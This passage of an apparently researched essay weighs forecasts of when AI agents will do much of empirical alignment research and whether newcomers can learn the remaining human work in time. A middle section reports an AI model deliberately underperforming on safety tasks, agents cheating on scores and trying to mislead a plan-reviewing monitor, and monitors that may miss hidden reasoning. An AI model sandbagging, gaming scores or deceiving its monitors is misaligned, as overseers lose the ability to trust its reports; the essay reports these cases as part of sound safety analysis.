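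Two forecasts from late November 2026 are about AI progress more broadly. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses the term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The researcher Ege Erdil was more sceptical in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI improving AI would produce systems better than any human expert.

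| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and co-authors | April 2025 | AI outperforms the best AI researchers | September 2027, in a scenario |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher works under supervision | March 2028, as a goal |
| Todd | November 2026 | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
| Legg | November 2026 | AI does what people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
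| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion makes AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Much of the thirteen-year spread comes from differing definitions. Someone could accept Legg's 65%, expect OpenAI to meet its goal, and still agree with Erdil about 2040. Most people cannot do alignment research, so an AI with a typical person's abilities might not be able to either. An AI could also run most alignment experiments long before it could do every job. OpenAI's date is therefore more relevant than Erdil's 2040 to a newcomer who hopes to run experiments.

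Some of the disagreement is real, mostly about how much faster AI progress goes when AI does the work. Researchers who work five times as fast do not make five times the progress, because they still wait for computing power and for experiments to finish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up in labour would double the overall pace. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly a fortyfold speed-up, about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. METR's later finding suggests that the pace has roughly doubled, although not all of that is due to AI. The finding surprised even some people who expected fast progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

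### Why the date for alignment may differ

Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because results in alignment research take longer to check. A coding agent can test its program within minutes. But they expect some of the harder faults to appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, so an agent may need many long runs to test a fix.

Companies can narrow this difference by putting more effort into safety. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that AI companies already have benchmarks for automating capabilities research and can buy training tasks for it, but that there are only a few narrow benchmarks for safety research. A large safety research benchmark would show which tasks people could safely hand to which models, and would give companies something to compete on. Companies also have a reason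 to use one. Anthropic, for example, says it has far more promising alignment directions than researchers to pursue them.

Some of this work takes less compute than one might expect. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. The earlier experiment cost about $18,000 in total. Experiments on larger models need more compute. Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. At that scale, capabilities research competes for the same chips as alignment research, and a company's priorities start to affect how soon AI systems do much of the alignment work.

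Distrust of AI agents could delay automation even after they are able to do the work. frmsaul notes that OpenAI caught one of its models, GPT-6 Astra, deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. In most cases the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. It warns that future models may not.

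If people have to check everything the agents produce, the research can go only as fast as the checking. Checking each of those 1,601 methods for an hour would take one full-time researcher about 40 weeks. A company might check only the highest-scoring methods, as Chen and colleagues mostly did, but that requires trusting the scores.

### What a slowdown would do to the deadline

A slowdown in AI development could also delay the automation of alignment research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes outside testing and would let the government block risky training, though Amodei opposes a general pause. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports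 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

Suppose that AI will do much of alignment research in two years, and that companies would otherwise build two much stronger models a year until then. A wait of 60 to 90 days for each of the four models would add eight to twelve months. A recruit who needs one year of training would then have nearly two productive years instead of one. The same delay would matter far less to someone who already expected ten productive years.

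The true gain would probably be smaller. Waits could overlap with testing that companies would do anyway, and agents would keep doing alignment research with existing models. Research can also easily move to other models. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the computing power allocated to them in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop.

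The effect of a slowdown on trainees also depends on how companies use the computing power it frees. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the option to slow or pause AI development would let alignment research keep up. If companies used a slowdown to run more alignment agents, AI might take over alignment experiments as soon as it would have otherwise, or sooner. The world would have longer to prepare for dangerous systems, but someone training to run those experiments would gain little.

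### Low, middle and high dates

The dates below are the author's reading of this evidence. "Much of empirical alignment research" means that agents do more than half of the experimental work that people did in 2025 (designing, coding, running and analysing experiments), to a standard researchers accept. People may still choose the questions. The middle date is later than OpenAI's goal because companies will need time to learn which results they can trust, and because goals are usually optimistic.

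| | Date | Time from December 2026 | What would make it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (about a 15% chance that it comes sooner) | Mid-2027 | Half a year | Anthropic's trend continues and holds for alignment work too |
| Middle (even odds) | End of 2028 | Two years | OpenAI roughly meets its goal, and checking the results adds some months |
| High (about a 15% chance that it comes later) | End of 2033 | Seven years | Results stay hard to trust, capabilities research takes most of the compute, or a long slowdown takes hold |

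## Which alignment work will still need people, and can newcomers learn it in time?

Even if agents run most alignment experiments by the end of 2028, people may still have to decide which experiments matter and whether to believe the results. Newcomers benefit from this only if they can learn to make those decisions within about two years.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, divides alignment work into three kinds according to what AI needs before it can take over each.

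| Kind of work | What it involves | What AI needs before it can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Designing and running experiments towards an agreed aim | Mostly the skills companies are already building to automate capabilities research |
| Conceptual research | Working out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it | Some way to tell good work from bad, such as curated training examples or benchmarks for conceptual research |
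| Direct alignment work | Making a particular model more aligned | Set-ups in which AI can audit training data or supervise training, and better judgment about what to look for |

Empirical research is science, such as testing whether a certain kind of data makes models deceptive. Direct work is engineering, such as searching the next model's training data for examples of it. Companies already automate some direct work by having AI models grade answers during training.

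Researchers usually design benchmarks as part of their experiments, and Cotton-Barratt thinks this is often the hardest part. In terms of what can be automated, though, benchmark design belongs with conceptual research, because there is no reliable signal that a design is right. An agent can lower a model's sycophancy score even if the benchmark misses the kind of sycophancy that matters. Checking the benchmark would require a better measure of sycophancy, and someone would have to judge that measure too. A bad benchmark also does more damage when experiments are easy to run, because it can misdirect hundreds of runs instead of a few.

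Conceptual researchers may also have less reason to fear that AI will make their training pointless. Cotton-Barratt argues that if AI can do conceptual research well, people have more or less solved alignment, because that AI could work out how to automate the rest. Recruits might then lose their careers, but the field would no longer need them much.

### Why tasks with a score go first

Africa lists five properties that determine how quickly AI takes over a research task: how easily someone can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. A task with a good automatic score does well on the first three. frmsaul adds that people can give such tasks even to an AI they don't trust, since anyone can check the score.

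Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, draws a similar line based on how people evaluate research. The easiest kind to evaluate is "number-go-up" work, where people only need to check whether a metric improved. Next is normal science, where they test hypotheses against data or check a proof. Conceptual research is hardest because, as in philosophy, people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Carlsmith considers much alignment research normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it.

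According to frmsaul, automating the scored tasks would free people to design metrics, build threat models (accounts of how an AI system could cause serious harm) and interpret surprising results. In Chen and colleagues' study, an automatic check passed all ten of the agents' best fixes, so someone still had to notice that every fixed model had become worse at following instructions and decide whether that side effect mattered.

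Africa predicted in March 2026 that AI would not substantially automate research taste or alignment-specific judgment within 18 months, or before about September 2027. Three of the five research agendas Africa was considering had not yet found the right precise questions. AI could suggest many candidate questions but could not reliably choose among them. Africa called the quantitative evidence for this thin, and thought a new way to verify claims about alignment could suddenly make the work much easier to automate.

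### Errors that reviewers miss

Before deploying a new model, a company has to estimate how likely it is that the model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that even well-meaning AI agents could lead a company to get this estimate badly wrong. They point out that researchers cannot safely test a powerful model by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real case.

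They also have to combine the results. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a hidden goal. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it one time in ten. In that case, a company that assumed independence would underestimate the risk a hundredfold, even if it reported each test correctly.

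Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in agents' research than in people's. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. A person would rarely make some of the remaining mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

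Bowkis and colleagues describe early stages of automation in which people set the targets and assemble the evidence. In later stages, agents propose new metrics and whole lines of research, while people evaluate the results and allocate resources, as a funding body does. People would still have work then, but they might not do it well. Bowkis and colleagues define the hardest tasks as those on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and a newcomer is unlikely to judge better than an experienced reviewer.

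Some checking is much easier. Before Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. A careful newcomer could probably learn to do this in weeks, although an AI agent might soon learn it too.

### What an hour of human work is worth

Partial automation can make human work more valuable. Suppose a researcher spends 80 hours of a project coding and running experiments, and 20 hours choosing the question, designing the measure and judging the results. If agents take over the 80 hours, the researcher can finish five projects in the time one used to take. If checking the agents' work adds 20 hours per project, the number falls to two and a half. A shortage of chips would reduce it further.

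Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) makes the same argument about AI research in general. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, each researcher will direct far more work than before. So the claim that human research counts for little after automation is wrong for people who can do the 20 hours of work that AI can't yet do, though it is nearly right for people who can only do the other 80.

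The same change means mentors give up more research when they spend time with students, since an hour of a mentor's judgment may now support five projects. The training lag can therefore grow even if students learn as fast as before.

### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviewees came from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviews were about technical work.

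Technical organisations mostly wanted iterators, who run experiments. But a majority expected connectors, who set new agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. Organisations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years (late 2027 to late 2030). They expected more demand for research taste, strategic judgment, and the ability to work with people and coordinate AI systems.

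Senior engineers were already getting much more out of AI tools than junior ones. The seniors noticed when an agent had designed code badly and told it what to change. Juniors often accepted the bad design and built on it until someone had to rewrite the code. If this holds for research too, a newcomer with an agent is a poor substitute for an experienced researcher with the same agent.

The main obstacle to hiring was a shortage of senior people who could supervise. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations with money to hire still looked for people who needed little help. They relied heavily on the opinions of trusted people who had worked with the candidate. Some larger organisations could supervise more people but could not get approval for the posts.

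The employers said that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to show whether a researcher is independent or does well only under close supervision. They wanted longer evaluations and structured assessments from mentors, covering taste, speed, communication and independence. Some also suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

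AI companies also need engineers to build safety methods into their products, where a fix for one behaviour must not damage others. MATS found that companies mostly fill these posts from their existing engineering staff, because the work requires years of industry experience and nobody can practise it outside a frontier lab. This work may well need people for longer than running small experiments will, but few newcomers can get these jobs.

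MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, and it gives no counts for most findings. One person conducted and analysed all the interviews. MATS also trains researchers for these employers, so it has an interest in the answers. When a reader asked how well the 2024 edition had held up, MATS replied that it had not expressly assessed this. It had the impression that the roles were still useful descriptions, but that the emphasis was shifting and AI companies now wanted something closer to a mix of connector and iterator.

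The forecasts about execution are easier to believe than those about connectors, because employers had already seen agents write their code, whereas demand for connectors depends on how organisations choose to grow. MATS notes that most organisations have had one connector, their founder, and that everyone else is an iterator. If agents replace the iterators, connectors could become more valuable without organisations hiring many more of them.

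### How people learn research taste

MATS calls research taste perhaps the most essential and most elusive skill to develop. That is a problem for newcomers, because the work likely to need humans longest depends on taste, which people think is the slowest skill to learn.

The usual explanation for the slowness is delayed feedback. Someone who designs an experiment may know by the next day whether it was a good one, so they can learn from perhaps 200 a year. If it takes six months to find out whether a research question was a good choice, someone working on one project at a time would learn from only four such choices before the end of 2028.

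People can learn more from each choice. Experienced researchers advise newcomers to write down what they expect before running an experiment, and to predict a mentor's answer before asking for it. When the mentor's answer differs from the prediction, the newcomer can ask what they missed. A mentor has seen many projects succeed and fail, so this gives the newcomer some of the benefit of projects they never ran. Reading papers helps in the same way, though journals rarely publish failed projects.

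This advice comes from researchers' own experience. Studies that follow newcomers and measure how their choice of questions improves would be much better evidence, but none seem to exist, so any estimate of how many years this takes is a guess. The length of a PhD is an upper estimate for people who learn quickly, because students also spend that time on coursework, teaching and writing.

Automation could make research taste easier or harder to acquire. If agents cut a six-month project to one month, a newcomer would see how six times as many choices turn out in the same period. But people have usually developed taste in paid jobs running experiments. If employers stop hiring juniors for that work, fellowships and universities will have to pay for that training instead.

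### How much taste AI systems have

AI systems are also acquiring research taste, which newcomers have to learn before AI does. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests the last two. The study gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research problems, one of which involved making models resist adversarial prompts. Participants only described experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate agent wrote all the code. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

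The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have improved more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified answers, so the result may not apply to much of conceptual alignment research.

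This is bad news for newcomers, because designing experiments for a given problem is the part of taste they would normally learn first. Models are weaker when they have to choose the problem. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models to read seven recent papers, propose cheap follow-up experiments and rank them. Other AI agents then ran and judged the experiments. The judges considered 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only about 5% of the experiments that ran opened a new direction. The experiments the models ranked first were not measurably better than the ones they had written down first. Kanke also cites a METR assessment of four frontier labs, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

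*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with the papers researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The models usually found the right problems but went wrong on the concrete approach, which is surprising given TasteVal's results. This may be because the models in TasteVal could run an experiment and learn from it, while those in *IdeaTaste* had only the literature.

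A proposal can be good even if no human paper matches it, but expert reviewers who did not know where the proposals came from rated such proposals lowest. However, none of the four fields was alignment, and the models tested included lightweight ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger models might do considerably better.

Training may also improve AI's research taste directly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citations to judge which research will have more impact, and its judgments remained accurate for later papers and unfamiliar fields. Citations are a weaker guide in alignment, where a widely cited method may not make a powerful system safer. Carlsmith also notes that the field is young and has few examples of good work to train on.

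Anthropic regards taste as a human advantage "for now" and suggests that AI may acquire it, as it has other skills it once lacked. Its evidence includes the test of next steps in research sessions, in which the share of cases where Claude's choice beat the researcher's rose from 51% to 64% within five months. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn, so the result does not show that Claude generally chooses better. The improvement is still a reason to doubt that people's advantage in taste will last a whole career.

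### Whether newcomers can start by directing agents

Newcomers may not need to master carrying out experiments before they learn to direct them. A research lead can judge an experiment without having written all its code, and a student who gives the coding to agents has more time to practise choosing questions. The study by Chen and colleagues came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, so a fellowship project can already consist of building benchmarks and supervising agents. But Anthropic selects its fellows carefully and gives them mentors, and the juniors MATS heard about often could not tell when an agent's work was bad. Newcomers probably need to run some experiments themselves, perhaps for months, to learn how experiments go wrong.

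A more serious objection is that agents may not need human direction. Researchers' ideas did not improve the results of Chen and colleagues' agents, even when five agents each started from a different idea. On average, these researchers had more safety experience than a newcomer could acquire by the end of 2028. If their ideas added nothing, a recruit who trains for two years to suggest methods may find no use for the skill.

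However, the experiment tested only one kind of guidance. Chen and colleagues say it does not test whether human ideas help, because both groups of agents had read the same human-written literature. People had also chosen the ten faults and the benchmarks for both groups. The result is good evidence against training people to propose fixes for faults that already have benchmarks, but it has little bearing on the value of finding a new fault or working out how to measure it.

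No study has measured how long people take to learn the remaining work, so the estimates below are rough guesses for someone who already programs well and has a mentor.

| Work | Time to learn | How exposed it is to automation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking benchmarks, transcripts and agents' results | 6–12 months | High for routine checks, lower where errors are subtle |
| Designing a measure for a known fault | 1–2 years | Moderate, since agents can draft measures but people have to judge them |
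| Building threat models and weighing a whole body of evidence | 3 years or more | Lower, with no reliable date |
| Setting a research agenda | Several years, with rare exceptions | Lower, with no reliable date |

Someone who starts now could do the first two kinds of work before the end of 2028, though perhaps only for a year or so before agents do much of both. That person would learn the other two in time only if AI acquires judgment more slowly than it learned to run experiments.

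## Do AI assistants let newcomers produce useful work sooner?

A newcomer with an AI assistant can do some research tasks before learning to do them unaided. Suppose a mentor asks a new fellow to test whether a certain kind of training data makes a model more sycophantic. The fellow has to find the relevant papers, get the mentor's code running, work out which parts to change, and write and debug a training script. Unaided, the fellow might need weeks, while a colleague who knows the code might need a day or two. An assistant can search the literature, explain the codebase, and write and debug the script.

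Newcomers should gain more from AI assistants than experienced researchers, who have less time to save. But newcomers are also less likely to notice the assistant's mistakes. Studies of other jobs suggest that on routine work, the time saved usually outweighs the mistakes missed. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of new alignment researchers working with and without AI, so the evidence has to come from customer support, software development and a few studies of experienced researchers.

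### Support workers in their first months

The clearest evidence about newcomers comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large software firm and its subcontractors. The firm gave them an assistant, built on GPT-3, that followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Because the firm introduced the assistant gradually, the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet.

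Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, and workers in their first month resolved about 0.7 more issues per hour. Workers with more than a year's experience did not improve. The most skilled workers were no more productive with the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

New workers resolved about 1.8 issues an hour at first, with or without the assistant. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 an hour in two months and passed 3 after five months, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5.

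Managers chose who got the assistant first, and they might have favoured stronger workers. But a pilot with about 50 workers, roughly half of them picked at random to use the assistant, gave similar results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated the effect from the date each worker's team first got access, which is less open to favouritism, and found a gain at least as large.

Research training may not shrink from eight months to two in the same way. Support workers see similar problems repeatedly, and the assistant seems to have passed on what the best workers already did. It helped most with moderately rare problems, which each worker seldom saw but for which the assistant had enough examples. When it had too few, it sometimes made no suggestion. An assistant can draw on thousands of earlier examples to help a newcomer fine-tune a small model with a standard method, but not to help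 one investigate a fault nobody has measured. Faced with such a fault, today's assistants would probably give a plausible answer instead of making no suggestion.

AI can make work faster or smoother without improving the result, even in customer support. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that AI improved workers' conversations with customers but didn't make workers better at resolving customers' problems. AI also disrupted the work of the top performers.

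### Developers on new and familiar code

Software development is closer to empirical alignment research. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave a random subset of their developers GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the developer types. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. The gain was statistically significant for recent hires and junior developers, but not for senior or long-serving developers.

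These results deserve some caution because Microsoft owns GitHub. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments and the academics analysed the data, though two of the coauthors work at Microsoft. Still, the results vary with experience in a similar way to those in customer support, where a different firm sold the tool.

METR first got a very different result with developers who knew their code well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. Tasks took longer with AI, even though the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. This is a good reason to be wary of fellows' and mentors'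 estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table shows the results of both trials.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
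| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the second set of results unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI. Some declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and the true speed-up was probably larger. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models do materially speed developers up.

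Neither METR trial included beginners, and developers in the second had a median of ten years' experience. Someone who has maintained a project for five years already knows where everything is and why it is there, which is much of what an assistant could tell a newcomer. The early-2025 slowdown is therefore weak evidence that AI would slow newcomers down, especially with tools from late 2026.

### Getting started and getting work reviewed

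New developers often spend their first days or weeks setting up software and finding documentation. *EngThrive* (2026), a paper on measuring software engineers' work, reports that an AI onboarding tool called FirstMate cut the time to a new hire's first pull request (a proposed change to shared code) by 65%. The tool did this by automating set-up, finding documentation and explaining how the codebase fits together. A fellow who joins a mentor's project loses time on the same tasks.

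When a company with about 4,000 developers gave new hires an easy first task, they made their first pull request 30% sooner than a control group and made 23% more pull requests over the next twelve months. Interviews suggested that the benefit came from setting up the tools and learning how the team worked. The figures are the company's own, and counting pull requests does not measure their quality.

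Someone also has to review the extra work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to study what happened after the firms adopted AI coding tools. AI agents increased code output by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But the number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the study could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

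In a fellowship, the reviewer is usually the mentor, who already has little time. Suppose a mentor has four fellows and takes two hours to check each experiment. If agents raise the fellows' combined output from four experiments a week to eight, checking takes sixteen hours a week instead of eight. The mentor will probably check less carefully or leave some of the work unread, so the extra experiments may not lead to more finished work.

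### What AI adds to research output

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that is the closest thing to a controlled trial on research work. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had AI, so this speed-up is the gain from a better model, and the gain over working without AI could be larger. Running time is also easy to measure, unlike the quality of most alignment research.

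Another way to estimate the effect is to start from how much more code researchers produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, used a standard economic model to estimate how much more research this represents:

increase in research output = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

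If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. The gain is less than eightfold because the other half of the work is no faster. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It could be below 2 if AI takes many more lines to do the same thing, or if researchers now write a lot of code that is barely useful.

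The same formula would predict a larger gain for newcomers, who tend to spend more of their time on code. If they spend 80% of their time on it, the formula gives 8^0.8, or about 5.3. But that assumes a newcomer's extra code is as useful as an Anthropic researcher's. A newcomer who misunderstands the question can now run five flawed experiments in the time one used to take, and those experiments would still be included in the predicted gain.

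People's own estimates of how much value AI adds to their work are lower than these. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. One reason the value estimates are lower is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have put in a simple chart.

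The survey's respondents were experienced, with an average of 12 years of programming, and may have overestimated their gains. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers' estimates were in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see the public results of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value.

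Records of what people did are also hard to interpret. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that AI sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. It treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true gain, because people choose to use AI on tasks that suit it.

### When a newcomer is likely to gain

The type of task explains much of the difference between these studies. AI helped junior developers and new support workers with tasks that many people had done before and that had a clear end point. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 improved management consultants' answers to some problems but could make their work worse on problems beyond its abilities. Newcomers may therefore gain a lot from AI on their first research task, which is often fairly routine, such as repeating an experiment on a different model.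 They may gain less when choosing what to test next, which is much more open-ended.

The 2025 and earlier trials probably understate how much time AI can save a newcomer today. The developers in Cui and colleagues' experiments had a tool that completed lines of code, whereas a current agent can write the whole script, run it and analyse the results. However, someone who types code and accepts suggestions sees most of what goes into an experiment, but a newcomer given a finished result may not know which checks the agent left out.

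The newcomer then has to decide whether the result is right. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 people who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. With AI, they all came up with ideas equally well, but people from distant fields did 13% worse than experts at carrying out the work. The employers who told MATS that junior engineers accept agents' bad designs had noticed much the same problem. Newcomers can catch some mistakes with simple habits, such as checking that an untrained model scores as expected and reading individual responses as well as the average, but they will still miss mistakes they have never learned to look for.

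Newcomers also can use less AI than researchers at large companies. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents, nearly twice the $12,000 a MATS fellow gets for computing over 12 weeks. A fellow can run a first experiment without hundreds of agents, but could not match a project that relies on them.

### A newcomer with AI compared with AI alone

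The trials of support workers and developers compared people who had AI with people who did not. Someone deciding whether to train a researcher would learn more from comparing newcomers who have AI with the AI working alone. If an agent could have run the same experiment from the same instructions, the newcomer's faster output should be credited to the agent.

Suppose a mentor has 100 research tasks that would each take a person a few hours. In a given period, a newcomer could finish 20 of them without AI and 60 with an agent. A typical trial would find that AI tripled the newcomer's output. But if the agent would have finished 46 of the tasks on its own, in line with OpenAI's October success rate, the newcomer added 14.

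The newcomer might add even less than that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. People sometimes overrule good advice and accept bad advice. The review is from 2024 and mostly covers decisions, so it may not apply to research with today's agents. But it shows that adding a person does not automatically improve the result, especially when the person knows less than the AI about the task.

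AI alone still leaves plenty of work undone. The models that Epoch AI tried fell short of its standard for an employee, and Owen (2026), also at Epoch, found early evidence in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development. But a newcomer might not meet an employee's standard either, and a newcomer with an agent helps only if they can fix the agent's mistakes.

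Agents may be closest to replacing the work newcomers do. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person with little background on it. The conference organiser AI Engineer compares that person to a software engineer in their first days at a job. An agent that can do a four-hour task by this measure can do roughly what a capable new hire would do in four hours. Someone who has worked on the project for years could be much quicker, or see that the task was not worth doing.

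"AI alone" usually means a mentor with AI, since someone has to choose the task and check the result. A newcomer can help by taking over some of that supervision. If a mentor spends ten hours a week directing agents, and a newcomer can do it with four hours of the mentor's help, the mentor gains six hours for other research. But if the newcomer misses serious errors, the mentor has to check everything again and may have less time than before. By this standard, the training lag ends when the mentor gets more done with the newcomer and the agents than with the agents alone, which could be long after the newcomer's first successful experiment.

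That standard also rises as agents improve. OpenAI's success rate in March 2026 was only 23%. If a newcomer with an agent could have finished 45 of the mentor's 100 tasks then, that would have been 22 more than the agent would have finished alone. If the pair could finish 60 by October, when the agent alone would finish 46, the newcomer would add only 14. The newcomer could move on to the tasks that agents still fail, but an assistant is least able to help with those.

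## Do people learn research skills faster with AI help?

A newcomer who finishes a task with an AI assistant may still be unable to do it alone, or to tell whether the assistant did it well. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school GPT-4 for some of their mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI. When the researchers took the chatbot away, those students did 17% worse than students who had never had it, so their practice scores were a poor measure of how much they had learned.

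*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a study in which AI let non-technical consultants do data-science tasks. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton because the consultants lost the extra ability when they no longer had access to it.

It hardly matters if researchers lack some skills, such as formatting charts, because they can still ask the AI. But if an agent reports that a new training method halves deception, a newcomer has to decide whether to believe it. Another copy of the same model may well make the same mistake, so the newcomer has to know enough to disagree with the AI. A test without AI measures that ability imperfectly, but much better than the amount of work someone finishes with AI.

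### Trials of AI as a tutor

An AI tutor explains the material, sets practice problems and comments on answers, but leaves the student to do the work. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 194 Harvard students took two physics lessons, one at home with an AI tutor and one in a class where they worked through problems with an instructor. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor. The median student spent 49 minutes on the tutor's lesson, compared with 60 in class.

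Kestin and colleagues did not trust GPT-4 to solve the problems, so they gave it a step-by-step solution to each one. That isn't possible for a research question whose answer is unknown. Students also took the test right after the lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered later.

Four longer trials had weaker results. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design AI tools for their own classes. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of the company's tutor in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial mathematics sessions. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland.

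The table gives effects in standard deviations. A gain of 0.26 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

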